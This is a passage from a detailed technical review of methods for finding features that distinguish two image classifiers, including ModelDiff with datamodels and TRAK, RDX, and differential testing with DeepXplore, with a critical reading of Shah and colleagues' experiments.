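Feather and colleagues acknowledge that their sensitivities are guaranteed only for infinitesimally small changes to the starting picture. For example, if a classifier's score includes the square of texture, the slope is zero at a texture of 0, so the Fisher information matrix shows no sensitivity to texture. Yet raising texture from 0 to 3 raises the score by 9. The matrix can also overstate the effect of a larger change, when a steep slope levels off after a short distance. Establishing that a classifier is invariant under a visible change therefore requires applying the change at full strength and measuring the output.

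The distortions also differ from picture to picture. To get a distinguishing transformation that people can use, a person has to look at many distortions and find a rule they share, such as "add noise to the smooth areas". This rule is a hypothesis that one can test on new pictures. The approach worked for AlexNet and ResNet50 because ordinary photographs contain both busy and smooth areas. When Feather and colleagues used pictures filled entirely with texture, the method still produced a pair of distortions, but they were harder to interpret.

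## How does ModelDiff find candidate transformations from training data?

ModelDiff looks for changes that people can name, which a gradient search rarely finds. It searches the training images, a finite list that both learning algorithms share, rather than the possible transformations, which Shah and colleagues considered too numerous and too hard to judge by formula.

ModelDiff is based on the idea that classifiers that use different features should depend on different training images. For example, when classifying a picture of a cat in an unusual pose, a classifier that relies on fur should depend mostly on training pictures with similar fur, while one that relies on outline should depend mostly on training pictures with a similar pose. If we know which training pictures matter to only one of the two classifiers, we can look for what those pictures have in common.

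### Datamodels

The obvious way to measure how much a classifier depends on a training image is to leave the image out and retrain. With tens of thousands of images this takes tens of thousands of experiments, and the effect of a single image would usually disappear in the random variation between training runs. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, estimate the contributions of all training images together. They train many models on random subsets of the training set S and fit a simple formula to the results. For a test image x and a subset S′, the formula is

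average margin on x after training on S′ ≈ θ · 1_S′

Here 1_S′ is a list with a 1 for every training image in S′ and a 0 for every other one. The datamodel θ is a list with one weight per training image, so the product adds up the weights of the images in the subset. (The fitted formula also has a constant term, left out here.)

Suppose the training set has three images. Image 1 shows a cat in the same pose as the test picture, image 2 shows a cat with similar fur, and image 3 shows something unrelated. If the datamodel is (3, 4, 0), training on images 1 and 2 should give a margin of 7, and training on images 1 and 3 should give a margin of 3.

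To find the weights, ModelDiff draws a random half of the training set, trains a model on it, records the model's margin on every test image, and repeats this thousands of times. For each test image it then chooses the θ that minimizes

Σₖ (f(x, Sₖ) − θ · 1_Sₖ)² + λ‖θ‖₁

where f(x, Sₖ) is the margin of the model trained on the subset Sₖ and ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of all the weights. The first part penalizes wrong predictions. The second part pushes most weights to exactly zero, on the assumption that a prediction doesn't depend on every training image. Shah and colleagues try 50 values of λ for each test image and keep the one that best predicts the margins of a tenth of the models, which they set aside for this purpose. The penalty matters a lot. Ilyas and colleagues found that without it, datamodels from 300,000 trained networks predicted worse than datamodels from 10,000 networks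 with the best λ.

Simple addition works, which is surprising because training a neural network is a long and highly nonlinear process. Ilyas and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They drew new random halves of the training set, trained 100 networks on each, and compared the average margins with the predicted ones. The correlation was above 0.99. The relation also held for individual pictures, so the high correlation was not just a result of pooling pictures that are easy for every network with harder ones. Datamodels predicted the effect of deleting hand-picked groups of training images almost as well, with a correlation of 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on a set of satellite photographs.

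Datamodels are also easy to compare because each weight belongs to a particular training image, so the hundredth weight always belongs to the hundredth image. The numbers in a network's internal representation have no such counterparts in another network. Datamodels can even be used to compare models without internal representations, such as decision trees.

### Residual datamodels

ModelDiff first divides each datamodel by its length, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Suppose algorithm 𝒜₁ produces models that use both outline and fur, and its datamodel for one picture is (3, 4, 0). This has a length of 5, so it becomes (0.6, 0.8, 0). A second algorithm, 𝒜₂, produces models that use only outline. Its datamodel for the same picture is (2, 0, 0), which becomes (1, 0, 0).

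The next step removes from the first datamodel the part that points along the second:

r = θ₁ − (θ₁·θ₂ / θ₂·θ₂) θ₂

This is the same calculation as Wang and Simoncelli's gradient projection, but the numbers now stand for training images rather than pixels. In the example, θ₁·θ₂ is 0.6 and θ₂·θ₂ is 1, so the residual datamodel is

r = (0.6, 0.8, 0) − 0.6 × (1, 0, 0) = (0, 0.8, 0)

Only training image 2, the picture with similar fur, has any weight left, so fur is a candidate for the feature that 𝒜₁ uses and 𝒜₂ does not.

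Finding features that only 𝒜₂ uses requires a second run with the roles swapped, which here gives the residual (1, 0, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0.64, −0.48, 0). Image 2 has a negative weight even though 𝒜₂'s models don't depend on it. The residual describes a change to the training set, with more of image 1 and less of image 2, that would raise 𝒜₂'s margin and leave 𝒜₁'s unchanged.

For normalized datamodels, the product θ₁·θ₂ is their cosine similarity. Shah and colleagues compared whole algorithms by examining its distribution over all test images in Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. ResNet50 networks pre-trained on ImageNet were more similar to smaller pre-trained networks than to ResNet50 networks trained from scratch, so pre-training affected the use of the training data more than network size did. Cosine similarity doesn't identify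 the feature responsible for a difference, so ModelDiff uses the residuals for that.

### Principal components and the explained variance gap

A single residual describes only one test image and may reflect an estimation error, so ModelDiff looks for patterns that recur in the residuals of many test images. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the residuals vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at a right angle to it, and so on. Each direction u has length 1 and contains one weight per training image, so it represents a weighted group of training images.

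A direction found in this way need not matter only to 𝒜₁. Each residual excludes what 𝒜₂ uses for the same test picture, but 𝒜₂ may depend on those training images for other test pictures. To check this, Shah and colleagues compute the explained variance gap,

Δ(u) = ‖Θ₁u‖² − ‖Θ₂u‖²

Each row of Θ₁ is 𝒜₁'s datamodel for one test picture, and Θ₂ is the same for 𝒜₂. To calculate ‖Θ₁u‖², we take the dot product of u with each row, square the results and add them up. With the cat as the only test picture and u = (0, 1, 0), the dot products are 0.8 for 𝒜₁ and 0 for 𝒜₂, so the gap is 0.8² − 0² = 0.64.

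A second test picture has the datamodel (1, 0, 0) under 𝒜₁ and (0, 1, 0) under 𝒜₂. Adding it changes the sums for training image 2 to 0.64 + 0 for 𝒜₁ and 0 + 1 for 𝒜₂, so the gap falls to −0.36. Training image 2 therefore matters more to 𝒜₂ across both pictures, although it matters more to 𝒜₁ for the cat picture alone.

The two sums are more informative than their difference. A gap of 0.64 could also come from sums of 10.64 and 10, in which case both algorithms would depend heavily on the same training images. Shah and colleagues plot both sums. In each of their three comparisons, the 100 strongest directions explained more of the variation in the datamodels of the algorithm they came from than in those of the other algorithm.

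### Proposition 1

Proposition 1 links the gap to the behaviour of trained models. It compares two ways of drawing a training set. In the first, every training image has a probability of 1/2 of being included. In the second, image i has a probability of (1 + uᵢ)/2, so images with a positive weight in u are more likely to be included and images with a negative weight are less likely. For each test image, we take the difference in average margin between the two and square it. According to the proposition, if the datamodels predict the margins exactly, Δ(u) equals the sum of these squares for 𝒜₁ minus the sum for 𝒜₂.

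For the cat, the direction (0, 1, 0) raises the probability of including image 2 from 1/2 to 1. If the normalized datamodels were exact, 𝒜₁'s average margin would rise by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 𝒜₂'s would stay the same. The difference between the squared changes would be 0.16, a quarter of the gap of 0.64. The factor of 1/4 arises because uᵢ is halved in the probabilities. The published proof omits it, but this doesn't affect which directions stand out, since the factor is the same for both algorithms and all directions.

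Real datamodels are never exact. Ilyas and colleagues point out that there may be too few trained models to find the best weights, and that even the best weights may fit badly because the true relation isn't a sum. For example, if the training set contains two nearly identical cats, removing either one may make no difference while removing both makes a large difference, and no pair of weights can fit that pattern. Normalizing also makes a datamodel inexact, since (0.6, 0.8, 0) no longer predicts margins of 7 and 3. The gap then compares changes relative to the length of each datamodel. The proposition is therefore a good reason to take a large gap seriously, but it doesn't guarantee anything about real networks.

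Even with exact datamodels, the proposition would only predict how margins on unchanged test images respond to reweighting the training data. A distinguishing transformation instead changes the test image and leaves the trained models fixed. The training images behind a direction might all show cobwebs, but they might also share a green background and a close-up view. Δ(u) is the same whichever of these the models use, so the effect of an image transformation has to be tested separately.

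### From a group of images to a transformation

For each direction, ModelDiff collects the test images whose residual datamodels align with it most closely. Shah and colleagues call each such group a distinguishing subpopulation. These groups are the method's final output, so a person or another program has to work out what the images in each group have in common.

The images in a group mostly belong to one class, so comparing them with random images of that class helps show what they share besides their class. In one group of spider images, for instance, every spider sat in front of a web, which set the group apart from other spider pictures.

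When the pictures alone are not enough, Shah and colleagues also use the datamodel weights. For every training image, they add up the sizes of its weights across the group, once for each algorithm, and look at the training images with the largest difference between the two sums. This helped with a group of dogs from CIFAR-10, whose pictures are only 32 by 32 pixels. The selected training images included black-and-white objects from other classes, which suggested that the shared feature was a black-and-white texture and not something specific to dogs.

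A program can also suggest names for a group. Shah and colleagues used CLIP, a network that measures how well a text matches an image, to score about 20,000 common English words. A word's score is its average match with the group minus its average match with the whole dataset. For example, if "bird" has a match of 0.30 with both, it scores 0. If "yellow" has a match of 0.26 with the group and 0.21 with the dataset, it scores 0.05. "Yellow" ranks higher, although "bird" matches the group better, because yellow is more common in the group than in the dataset. For one Waterbirds group, the top words included "yellow", "lemon" and "sulphur". For another they included "florists", "faces" and "counselors", so a person still had to decide that the group was about human faces and not flowers.

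The last steps are to build a transformation that adds the feature to any image, such as by overlaying a half-transparent cobweb or pasting a patch, and to measure its effect as the formal definition requires. Shah and colleagues averaged the change in confidence over all test images and 500 models per algorithm, then repeated the measurement with stronger and weaker versions of each feature. Adding a cobweb raised confidence in "spider" far more in models trained with random cropping and flipping than in models trained without them.

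ModelDiff can find differences between two algorithms even in test images on which their models agree. A simpler method that looked only at images where the models' answers differ would miss these. Shah and colleagues tested ModelDiff by removing the images on which the models disagreed and running the analysis again on the rest. Four of the six directions they had studied barely changed, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 between the old and new versions. The other two came from Waterbirds, where the similarity was 0.977 for yellow and 0.740 for human faces. The filter must have removed many Waterbirds images, because the networks with and without ImageNet pre-training had accuracies of about 89% and 64% there.

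ModelDiff can only separate features that vary independently in the training data. Suppose that every spider in the training set sits on a web and that no other picture contains a web. A model that recognizes the web and a model that recognizes the spider's body would then learn from the same photographs, so their datamodels could be nearly identical and the residuals mostly noise. ModelDiff could therefore miss the difference between the models, even though they would classify a picture of a web without a spider differently.

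### The cost of training so many models

Datamodels take a lot of computation because every subset requires training a new model. The same trained models work for all test images, but each algorithm needs its own set. Shah and colleagues trained 120,000 models per algorithm for Living17, which contains ImageNet photographs of 17 kinds of animals, and 50,000 per algorithm for Waterbirds and for CIFAR-10. With heavily optimized code, Ilyas and colleagues could train a small CIFAR-10 network in 17 seconds on one A100, a data-centre graphics chip, so 50,000 networks would take about ten days on a single chip. Living17 and Waterbirds pictures have 49 times as many pixels as CIFAR-10 pictures, and their networks are larger.

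Fewer models may be enough. On Waterbirds, Shah and colleagues estimated the datamodels again from 5,000 models instead of 50,000. The average cosine similarity between the two versions was above 0.9, and their main directions explained similar amounts of variation. But Waterbirds has by far the smallest training set of the three, so there were fewer weights to estimate:

| Dataset | Training images | Models per algorithm | Models per training image |
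|---|---|---|---|
| Living17 | 88,400 | 120,000 | 1.4 |
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 50,000 | 10.4 |
| Waterbirds, reduced | 4,795 | 5,000 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 1.0 |

The reduced Waterbirds run had about as many models per training image as the full Living17 and CIFAR-10 runs. Its results suggest that Waterbirds needed fewer than 50,000 models, but not that a tenth of the models would be enough for Living17 or CIFAR-10.

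### TRAK as a cheaper source of weights

ModelDiff doesn't depend on how the weights were obtained, so any method that gives each training image a weight for each test image can replace the regression. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, present one that needs far fewer trained models. It uses gradients with respect to a network's own weights, not with respect to pixels, to estimate how the output would change if a training image were missing:

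1. Approximate the trained network by a linear one, in which the output changes in proportion to any change in the network's weights. A gradient, with one number per network weight, then represents each image.
2. Multiply each gradient by a random matrix to shorten it to k numbers, for instance 4,000. This roughly preserves the products between gradients. The shortened gradient of test image z is φ(z), and that of training image i is φᵢ.
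3. Give training image i the score φ(z)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ (1 − pᵢ), where Φ is the table of all the φᵢ and pᵢ is the network's confidence in the correct class of training image i.
4. Repeat this for several networks trained on different random subsets, and average the results.
5. Move every score towards zero by a fixed amount, and set those that would cross zero to zero.

As an example of the formula in step 3, suppose k is 2 and three training images have the shortened gradients (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1). Then (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ is diag(1, 0.5). If a test image has the gradient (0, 1), the first training image scores 0 because its gradient is orthogonal to the test image's. The other two share the test image's gradient, so each gets a weight of 0.5, which is multiplied by one minus the network's confidence on that image. If the confidence is 0.9 on one and 0.6 on the other, their scores are 0.5 × 0.1 =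 0.05 and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the image on which the network was less confident has more influence.

Park and colleagues repeated ModelDiff's Living17 comparison with TRAK scores in place of datamodels and again found the spiders on webs, using about a hundredth of the computation. This appears to be the only published use of TRAK within ModelDiff. Three of the five authors had also worked on ModelDiff, and they knew in advance which feature the analysis should find. It is not yet known whether TRAK would lead to a feature that nobody has identified.

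TRAK scores take less compute than datamodel weights, but they also differ from them. On CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.26 when TRAK used 100 trained networks, though older gradient methods reached 0.03 at best. Yet in another test, TRAK with 100 networks was about as good as datamodels from 50,000 networks at finding training images whose removal makes networks misclassify a given picture.

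*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou et al., 2026) helps explain how such inaccurate scores can be useful. It compares TRAK's score for a training image with the image's true influence, the change in the output after removing that image and retraining. The linear approximation in step 1 can cause an error as large as the influence itself, but the formula in step 3 adds almost no further error. Because of the error from step 1, TRAK does not rank training images reliably, but it generally scores strong influences well above weak ones.

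The random shortening in step 2 is riskier. If the network has d weights, shortening multiplies the influence of a training image identical to the test image by about k/d, but that of an unrelated image by only about √(k/d). Suppose the two influences are 3 and 1. With k/d at 1/4, they become 0.75 and 0.5, which preserves their order. With k/d at 1/16, they become 0.19 and 0.25, so the unrelated image now has the larger influence. In a simulation with 200 weights, Tong and colleagues divided the 5th percentile of related influences by the 95th percentile of unrelated ones. The ratio was 1.66 for the true influences, 1.42 with k at 75% of d, 0.89 at 25% and 0.42 at 10%.

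Their main theorems only cover models with fewer weights than training images. The Living17 networks have over 11 million weights and were trained on 88,400 images, so a k of a few thousand would be less than a thousandth of d. TRAK's success with these networks shows that the simulation's percentages don't carry over directly. Park and colleagues found that on two classes of CIFAR-10, a larger k improved the predictions only up to a point and then made them worse. They suspect that shortening the gradients also suppresses noise.

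Errors in the estimated datamodels affect ModelDiff most when they differ between the two algorithms. If both algorithms have the datamodel (0.6, 0.8, 0) but the estimate for 𝒜₁ is (0.8, 0.6, 0), the residual has a length of 0.28 even though the true datamodels are identical. Principal component analysis filters out such errors if they vary randomly from picture to picture, but not if they follow a pattern. Proposition 1 doesn't guard against them, because it assumes exact weights. The test on transformed images can reject the false candidates they produce, so the main drawbacks of using TRAK are likely to be that some candidates fail the test and some real differences are missed.

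### Comparing representations instead

Datamodels and TRAK both require the training images, which a company may not release along with its classifier. Representational Difference Explanations (RDX), a method by Kondapaneni and colleagues, needs only two trained networks and a set of images. It searches for groups of images that are close together in one network's representation but far apart in the other's.

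For every picture i, RDX ranks all other pictures by their distance from it, so the nearest has rank 1. It does this separately in A and in B and compares the ranks D_A and D_B of each picture j:

G = tanh( γ (D_A − D_B) / min(D_A, D_B) )

G is negative if the two pictures are closer together in A. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1, and γ sets how quickly it approaches those limits. A picture with rank 1 in A and rank 101 in B gives a fraction of −100, while ranks of 500 and 600 give only −0.2, although they also differ by 100. RDX therefore focuses on pictures that are near neighbours in at least one network. A clustering algorithm then groups the pictures with strongly negative values, and the user sees a grid of 9 to 25 pictures from each group.

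Kondapaneni and colleagues tested RDX on differences they had created themselves. One model scored birds on 112 features, such as wing pattern, and they deleted the score for spotted wings from a copy. RDX produced a group in which the copy mixed birds with and without spotted wings. An older method that analysed each model separately gave nearly identical groups for both. RDX also found differences they had not created. For example, DINOv2, an image network from Meta, put tan gibbons and gibbons with white fur on their chins in separate clusters, while its predecessor DINO mixed them together.

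A group like this could serve the same purpose as a distinguishing subpopulation. With the gibbons, for example, one could change the fur colour in a picture and measure how two classifiers built on these networks respond. But such a group is weaker evidence than one from ModelDiff, because it comes from representations, whereas datamodels predict a classifier's margins. When Kondapaneni and colleagues compared two networks on photographs of maple trees, only some of the groups matched differences in classification. RDX must also store a number for every pair of pictures. Kondapaneni and colleagues ran it on up to 5,000 pictures, which make 25 million pairs, while the 88,400 training images of Living17 would make 7.8 billion.

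## What differences did ModelDiff find between image classifiers?

Shah and colleagues ran ModelDiff on three pairs of learning algorithms. The two algorithms in each pair differ in a routine decision about how to train an image classifier. The results date from 2022 and 2023. The networks were all ResNets, a type of convolutional network, and were small even for that time.

| Dataset | Network | Training choice | Average accuracy |
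|---|---|---|---|
| Living17 | ResNet18 | Random cropping and flipping of training pictures | 89.2% with, 81.9% without |
| Waterbirds | ResNet50 | Pre-training on ImageNet | 89.1% with, 63.6% without |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet9 | Noise in the training steps | 93.3% with high noise, 89.5% with low noise |

None of these pairs is equally accurate, so a comparison of accuracies would already have shown that the networks differ. It would not have shown which features they use differently. For each pair, Shah and colleagues identified two such features and built a transformation that adds each one to a picture. The table gives the average changes in confidence, in percentage points:

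| Transformation | Class | More affected networks | Their change | Change in the other networks | Other figures in the preprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider web, 30% opacity | Spider | With cropping and flipping | +11 | +1 | +13 and +1; +15 and +1 |
| Yellow dots, 30% opacity | Salamander | With cropping and flipping | +14 | +2 | None |
| Yellow square, 40 pixels wide | Land bird | Without pre-training | +12 | −4 | +9 and −2 |
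| Human face, size not stated | Land bird | With pre-training | +4 | −1 | +3 and 0 |
| Black-and-white patch, 6 pixels wide | Dog | Low noise | +14 | +9 | +11 and +8 |
| Two rectangles, 8 pixels wide | Truck | Low noise | +7 | +2 | +5.5 and +1.5 |

The last column is there because the preprint gives conflicting figures for five of the six effects. For the spider web, the larger effect is 15 points in the introduction, 11 in the main text and 13 in a figure caption. The preprint states the opacity only for the 11-point figure, and the other two may come from stronger or weaker versions of the same transformation. The same networks are more affected whichever figures are used.

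A distinguishing transformation must leave one classifier's output unchanged, but Shah and colleagues give no values for the thresholds ε and δ. If a change of at least 5 points counts as an effect and a change of at most 2 points counts as none, the spider web, the yellow dots and the rectangles qualify. The yellow square and the black-and-white patch fail because they also changed the other networks' outputs, and the human face fails because its effect was too small.

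### Cropping, spider webs and yellow dots

The Living17 comparison is the best controlled of the three, because all the networks had the same architecture, learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data. One group trained on the original pictures. For the other group, the training program cut out a random part of each picture, enlarged it to full size and sometimes mirrored it. Such changes, called data augmentation, are a standard way to add variety to a limited set of pictures.

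ModelDiff produced one group of test pictures showing spiders on webs and another showing salamanders with yellow spots on black skin. The spider web overlay was a random crop of a fixed grey pattern, placed over test pictures that included bears and foxes. The average confidence in "spider" starts at about 6%, so a rise of 11 points nearly triples it. Because the average starts so low, falls on some pictures could have offset only a little of any larger rise on others in the networks trained without augmentation.

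Shah and colleagues also varied the minimum crop size used in training. Both overlays had a larger effect as they lowered this minimum from 100% of the picture (no cropping) to the usual default of 8%. A caption in the appendix mistakenly reverses this relationship. The reversed version would contradict the main result, in which networks trained without cropping barely reacted to the overlays.

The crop-size experiment links the difference to cropping rather than mirroring, and it suggests an explanation. A small crop from a photograph of a spider may contain only web but is still labeled "spider", so the network learns to associate webs with that label. Similarly, a small crop of a salamander may contain only spotted skin. One could test this by forcing every crop to include part of the animal's body and checking whether the effect disappears.

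Augmentation raised accuracy by about 7 points but made the networks easier to mislead with a cobweb. Shah and colleagues call the two effects a co-occurrence bias, meaning reliance on something that often appears next to the object, and a texture bias. They suggest that biases confined to particular classes may help explain why augmentation improves accuracy more for some classes than for others.

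Both features came from the directions that matter more to the networks trained with augmentation. ModelDiff also found directions that matter more to the networks trained without it, but Shah and colleagues didn't turn any of them into a transformation. Their results therefore don't show which features augmentation makes networks use less.

### Pre-training, yellow squares and human faces

The Waterbirds training set has only 4,795 pictures, and its backgrounds are misleadingly informative, because the type of bird and the type of background usually match. The networks trained from scratch had an accuracy of only 5.7% on their worst combination of bird and background. They nearly always gave the wrong answer there, as a classifier would if it went by the background. The pre-trained networks reached 63.9% on their worst combination. (The main text gives 63.9% as the average accuracy of the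 networks trained from scratch, apparently by mistake.)

The pictures in the first test group had yellow birds or yellow objects in the background, and all were labelled as land birds. Adding a yellow square 40 pixels wide, which covers about 3% of a picture, raised the from-scratch networks' confidence in "land bird" by 12 points and lowered the pre-trained networks' confidence by 4 points. That fall is as large as the rise that the paper counts as an effect for faces, yet the main text and appendix treat the pre-trained networks as insensitive to yellow.

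Part of the contrast could come from measuring sensitivity by changes in confidence, since confidence barely changes when a network is already nearly certain. Pre-trained networks may be more certain on average, as their higher accuracy suggests, and would then seem less sensitive than they are. But this can't explain the whole difference, because their confidence moved in the opposite direction.

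The pattern was reversed for human faces. ModelDiff produced a group of land birds with people's faces in the background, so Shah and colleagues collected about 300 faces from ImageNet photographs and pasted them into the backgrounds of the test pictures. Confidence in "land bird" rose by up to 4 points in the pre-trained networks and did not change significantly in the networks trained from scratch. However, with only two classes, an average change near zero is weak evidence that those networks ignored the faces.

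Each patch partly serves as a control for the other. If pasting in any patch at all were enough to affect the from-scratch networks, the faces should have affected them too. The same reasoning suggests that something about the faces affected the pre-trained networks, but it could be something other than the face itself, such as the style of ImageNet photographs, which these networks had already been trained on.

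ImageNet has no "land bird" label that could have linked faces to land birds, so the networks more likely learned to detect faces during pre-training and then learned the link from the Waterbirds pictures. A network trained from scratch on 4,795 pictures may never learn to detect a face. Shah and colleagues relate their result to earlier findings that pre-training makes networks more robust to some misleading features while passing others on to them.

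To check whether network size was responsible, they tested pre-trained ResNet18 networks, which reacted to both patches much as the pre-trained ResNet50 networks did. The learning rate is harder to rule out. The main text describes the settings as identical except for pre-training, but according to the appendix, the pre-trained networks had a fixed learning rate of 0.005, while the rate for the others started at 0.01 and dropped to a fifth of its value every 15 passes through the data. The CIFAR-10 comparison suggests that the learning rate can also affect which features a network uses.

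### Learning rate and batch size

Networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step, the training program takes a random batch of pictures, computes how to change the weights to reduce the loss on that batch, and moves the weights slightly in that direction. The learning rate sets the size of the move. Small batches make the direction more erratic, and a high learning rate makes each move larger, so both add noise to training.

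Shah and colleagues compared a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 256 pictures with a learning rate of 0.02 and batches of 1,024. The ratio of learning rate to batch size, a rough measure of the noise, starts 20 times higher in the first case. It then falls during training because the program halved the higher rate every 20 passes and left the lower one fixed.

The black-and-white patch gave the weakest of the six results. It raised confidence in "dog" by 14 points in the low-noise networks and by 9 in the high-noise ones, so both groups reacted to it and differed only in degree. The patch's design may explain this. Shah and colleagues wanted to test whether low-noise networks rely on black-and-white texture, which also occurs on objects other than dogs. But they describe the patch in the appendix as loosely resembling a dog's nose, which is good evidence of a dog, so it isn't surprising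 that both groups reacted. A patch of black and white stripes would have tested the hypothesis better.

The rectangles separated the networks more clearly. They resemble the windows or the boxy front of a truck, and they raised confidence in "truck" from an average of about 10% to 17% in the low-noise networks and to 12% in the high-noise ones. According to a theory by Yuanzhi Li, Colin Wei and Tengyu Ma, a low learning rate makes networks memorize patterns that are easy to fit but generalize badly. Shah and colleagues see the simplicity of the two features as support for this theory. Since they changed the learning rate and the batch size together, their result doesn't show which one caused the difference.

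A caption in the appendix seems to contradict the main finding, but it probably has "higher" where it should have "lower", because the text beside it matches the main finding. The caption describes the high-noise networks as more sensitive to both patches, on average across all classes. This could be true even if the main finding is correct. Confidences add up to 100%, so a 14-point rise for "dog" in the low-noise networks means a total change of at least 28 points across all classes. The minimum for the high-noise networks is 18 points, but their total could be larger if the patch also moved confidence between other classes, such as from "ship" to "cat".

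### Making the features stronger

For all six transformations, the gap between the two groups of networks widened as Shah and colleagues made the overlay more opaque or the patch larger. The differences are therefore unlikely to depend on a lucky choice of opacity or size. We would also expect the gap to widen this way if the added feature causes the change in confidence.

The gap can widen even when both sides change, however. If a larger black-and-white patch raised "dog" confidence by 20 points in one group and 12 in the other, the gap would grow from 5 points to 8, but the effect on the less affected group would move even further from zero. Strong transformations are also less natural. A large yellow square may cover the bird, and a network could react to the loss of the bird rather than to the colour. A grey square of the same size would reveal this, but Shah and colleagues report no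 such control.

### How people and CLIP named the features

Shah and colleagues named all six features by looking at the pictures ModelDiff had grouped together. The webs and yellow birds stand out, but for the trucks and dogs they also had to look at the training images behind each group. For the trucks, these included pictures with high-contrast rectangles in the background.

ModelDiff used CLIP, the network that matches images with text, only for Waterbirds, and only to see whether it would produce the names already chosen for the groups. Its suggestions for the first group included both "canary" and "yellow", so the feature could be a kind of bird or just a colour. The yellow square favours colour, because it raised confidence in "land bird" without looking like any bird.

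CLIP might do worse on the other datasets, because single words describe a colour or an object better than an arrangement of rectangles. A word's score also depends on comparing the group with the whole dataset, so "spider" could rank above "web" for a Living17 group that is almost all spiders. Comparing the group with other spider pictures would avoid this.

The six features also come from only some of the 17 directions whose picture groups appear in the appendix, and not always from the strongest. The spider web came from the second-strongest direction in Living17 and the yellow dots from the fifth. Shah and colleagues don't report whether they tried to name the features in the other 11 directions, or whether any transformation failed. All six published transformations affected the expected networks more, but a new user can't tell from this how often a guess based on a ModelDiff group will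 be right.

### Pictures on which the predictions agree

For Living17 and CIFAR-10, the directions ModelDiff found barely changed when Shah and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the pictures on which the two groups' most common answers matched. This is evidence against the possibility that ModelDiff only found the pictures that one group got wrong, which could have happened because the networks in each pair differed in accuracy.

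The evidence is weaker for Waterbirds, where the human-face direction changed considerably. With two classes, a 25-point difference in accuracy means the networks disagree on at least a quarter of the pictures. If the most common answers are about as accurate as a typical network's, the filter removed more than 1,400 of the 5,794 test pictures. Shah and colleagues report that the new direction still produced birds with faces in the background, but the large change suggests the pictures on which the networks disagreed contributed a lot to the original finding.

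The test concerns the directions in the training data, not the transformations. Shah and colleagues measured the effects of the overlays and patches on all test pictures together, so their results don't show how much adding a cobweb changes confidence on the pictures where the networks had agreed.

### Replications and later use

No independent group appears to have published a replication of these results or a new application of ModelDiff. The closest to a replication is the TRAK experiment by Park and colleagues, who include three of the original authors. Shah, Park and colleagues had presented the Waterbirds comparison in a 2022 workshop paper, *A Unified Framework for Comparing Learning Algorithms*, and Shah's 2025 MIT thesis covers the same three comparisons as the conference paper. The code is public, and Shah and colleagues last updated it in August 2023. By September 2025, five other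 users had copied it to their own GitHub accounts.

The *model diffing* page on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, lists ModelDiff as similar to techniques for reviewing a model by examining what has changed since an earlier version. *Model-diff* (2024) is a different method with almost the same name. It searches for inputs to which two language models assign different probabilities.

One likely reason for the lack of later applications is that training current large vision models tens of thousands of times would be extremely expensive. Recent comparisons of such models tend to use their representations, which requires no retraining. For example, *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (2026) tries to predict how much several large vision models will disagree in their representations of a given picture.

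## How can image generators produce pictures that split two classifiers?

A search with an image generator needs only the two trained classifiers, whereas ModelDiff needs the training images and tens of thousands of training runs. The search can also produce pictures that no dataset contains. It builds on differential testing, a software engineering technique in which a tester gives the same input to several programs that should do the same job and looks for different outputs. If two compilers translate the same code and the resulting programs behave differently, at least one compiler probably has a bug. The tester doesn't need to know the right answer to notice this. William McKeeman described the technique in 1998, and engineers have since used it on compilers, PDF viewers and the software that checks websites' security certificates.

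### DeepXplore

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, brought differential testing to neural networks. They start from a picture x that several networks all put in the same class c. They pick one network j at random and change the pixels, following the gradient, to increase

Σ F_k(x)[c] − λ₁ F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ f_n(x), where the sum runs over all networks k except j

Here F_k(x)[c] is network k's confidence in class c. The sum favors inputs that keep the other networks confident, and the next term favors inputs that make network j less confident. A smaller λ₁ puts more weight on preserving the other networks' predictions. With two networks and λ₁ = 1, these terms are the difference between the two confidences.

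The last term is meant to increase neuron coverage, the share of a network's internal units (neurons) that at least one test picture activates beyond a threshold. This measure is modeled on code coverage, the share of a program's lines that a set of tests runs. At each step, the search picks a neuron n that no test picture has activated yet and tries to raise its output f_n(x). Pei and colleagues added this term because a search for disagreement alone might keep finding versions of the same failure.

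The term had a modest effect. In three experiments with 2,000 handwritten digits, it raised coverage by just over one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%. The average distance between a changed picture and its starting picture grew by 7% to 30%. Pei and colleagues call this distance "diversity", although it doesn't measure how much the changed pictures differ from each other.

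To keep the pictures realistic, DeepXplore allows only certain changes, such as brightening or darkening the whole picture, or adding small black rectangles that imitate dirt on a lens. Using only lighting changes and 2,000 starting pictures per network, it found between 827 and 1,968 disagreements for each of three digit classifiers and at least 1,969 for each of three ImageNet classifiers. It also worked on self-driving software, where one network correctly steered left on a photograph of a road but steered right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version.

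DeepXplore sets the direction and size of the brightness change separately for each picture. The thousands of disagreements it found therefore don't show that one network is consistently more sensitive to darkness than another. Although darkening is easy to name, these results don't establish it as a distinguishing transformation. Testing that would require darkening every picture by the same amount and comparing the networks' outputs.

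Nearly identical networks are harder to separate. Pei and colleagues compared a small digit classifier with slightly altered versions of itself. When the number of filters in each layer differed by one, the search took about 70 steps on average to find a disagreement. When the training sets differed by one picture out of 60,000, it found none within 1,000 steps. Differential testing also can't reveal a mistake that all the tested networks make, and neither can the later methods.

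### Searching a generator instead of the pixels

In *SINVAD*, Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020) objected that pictures like DeepXplore's are unlikely to occur in practice, so it is unclear whether the failures matter or how to fix them. Nearly all combinations of pixel values look like static, and a search that can change any pixel easily produces such an image.

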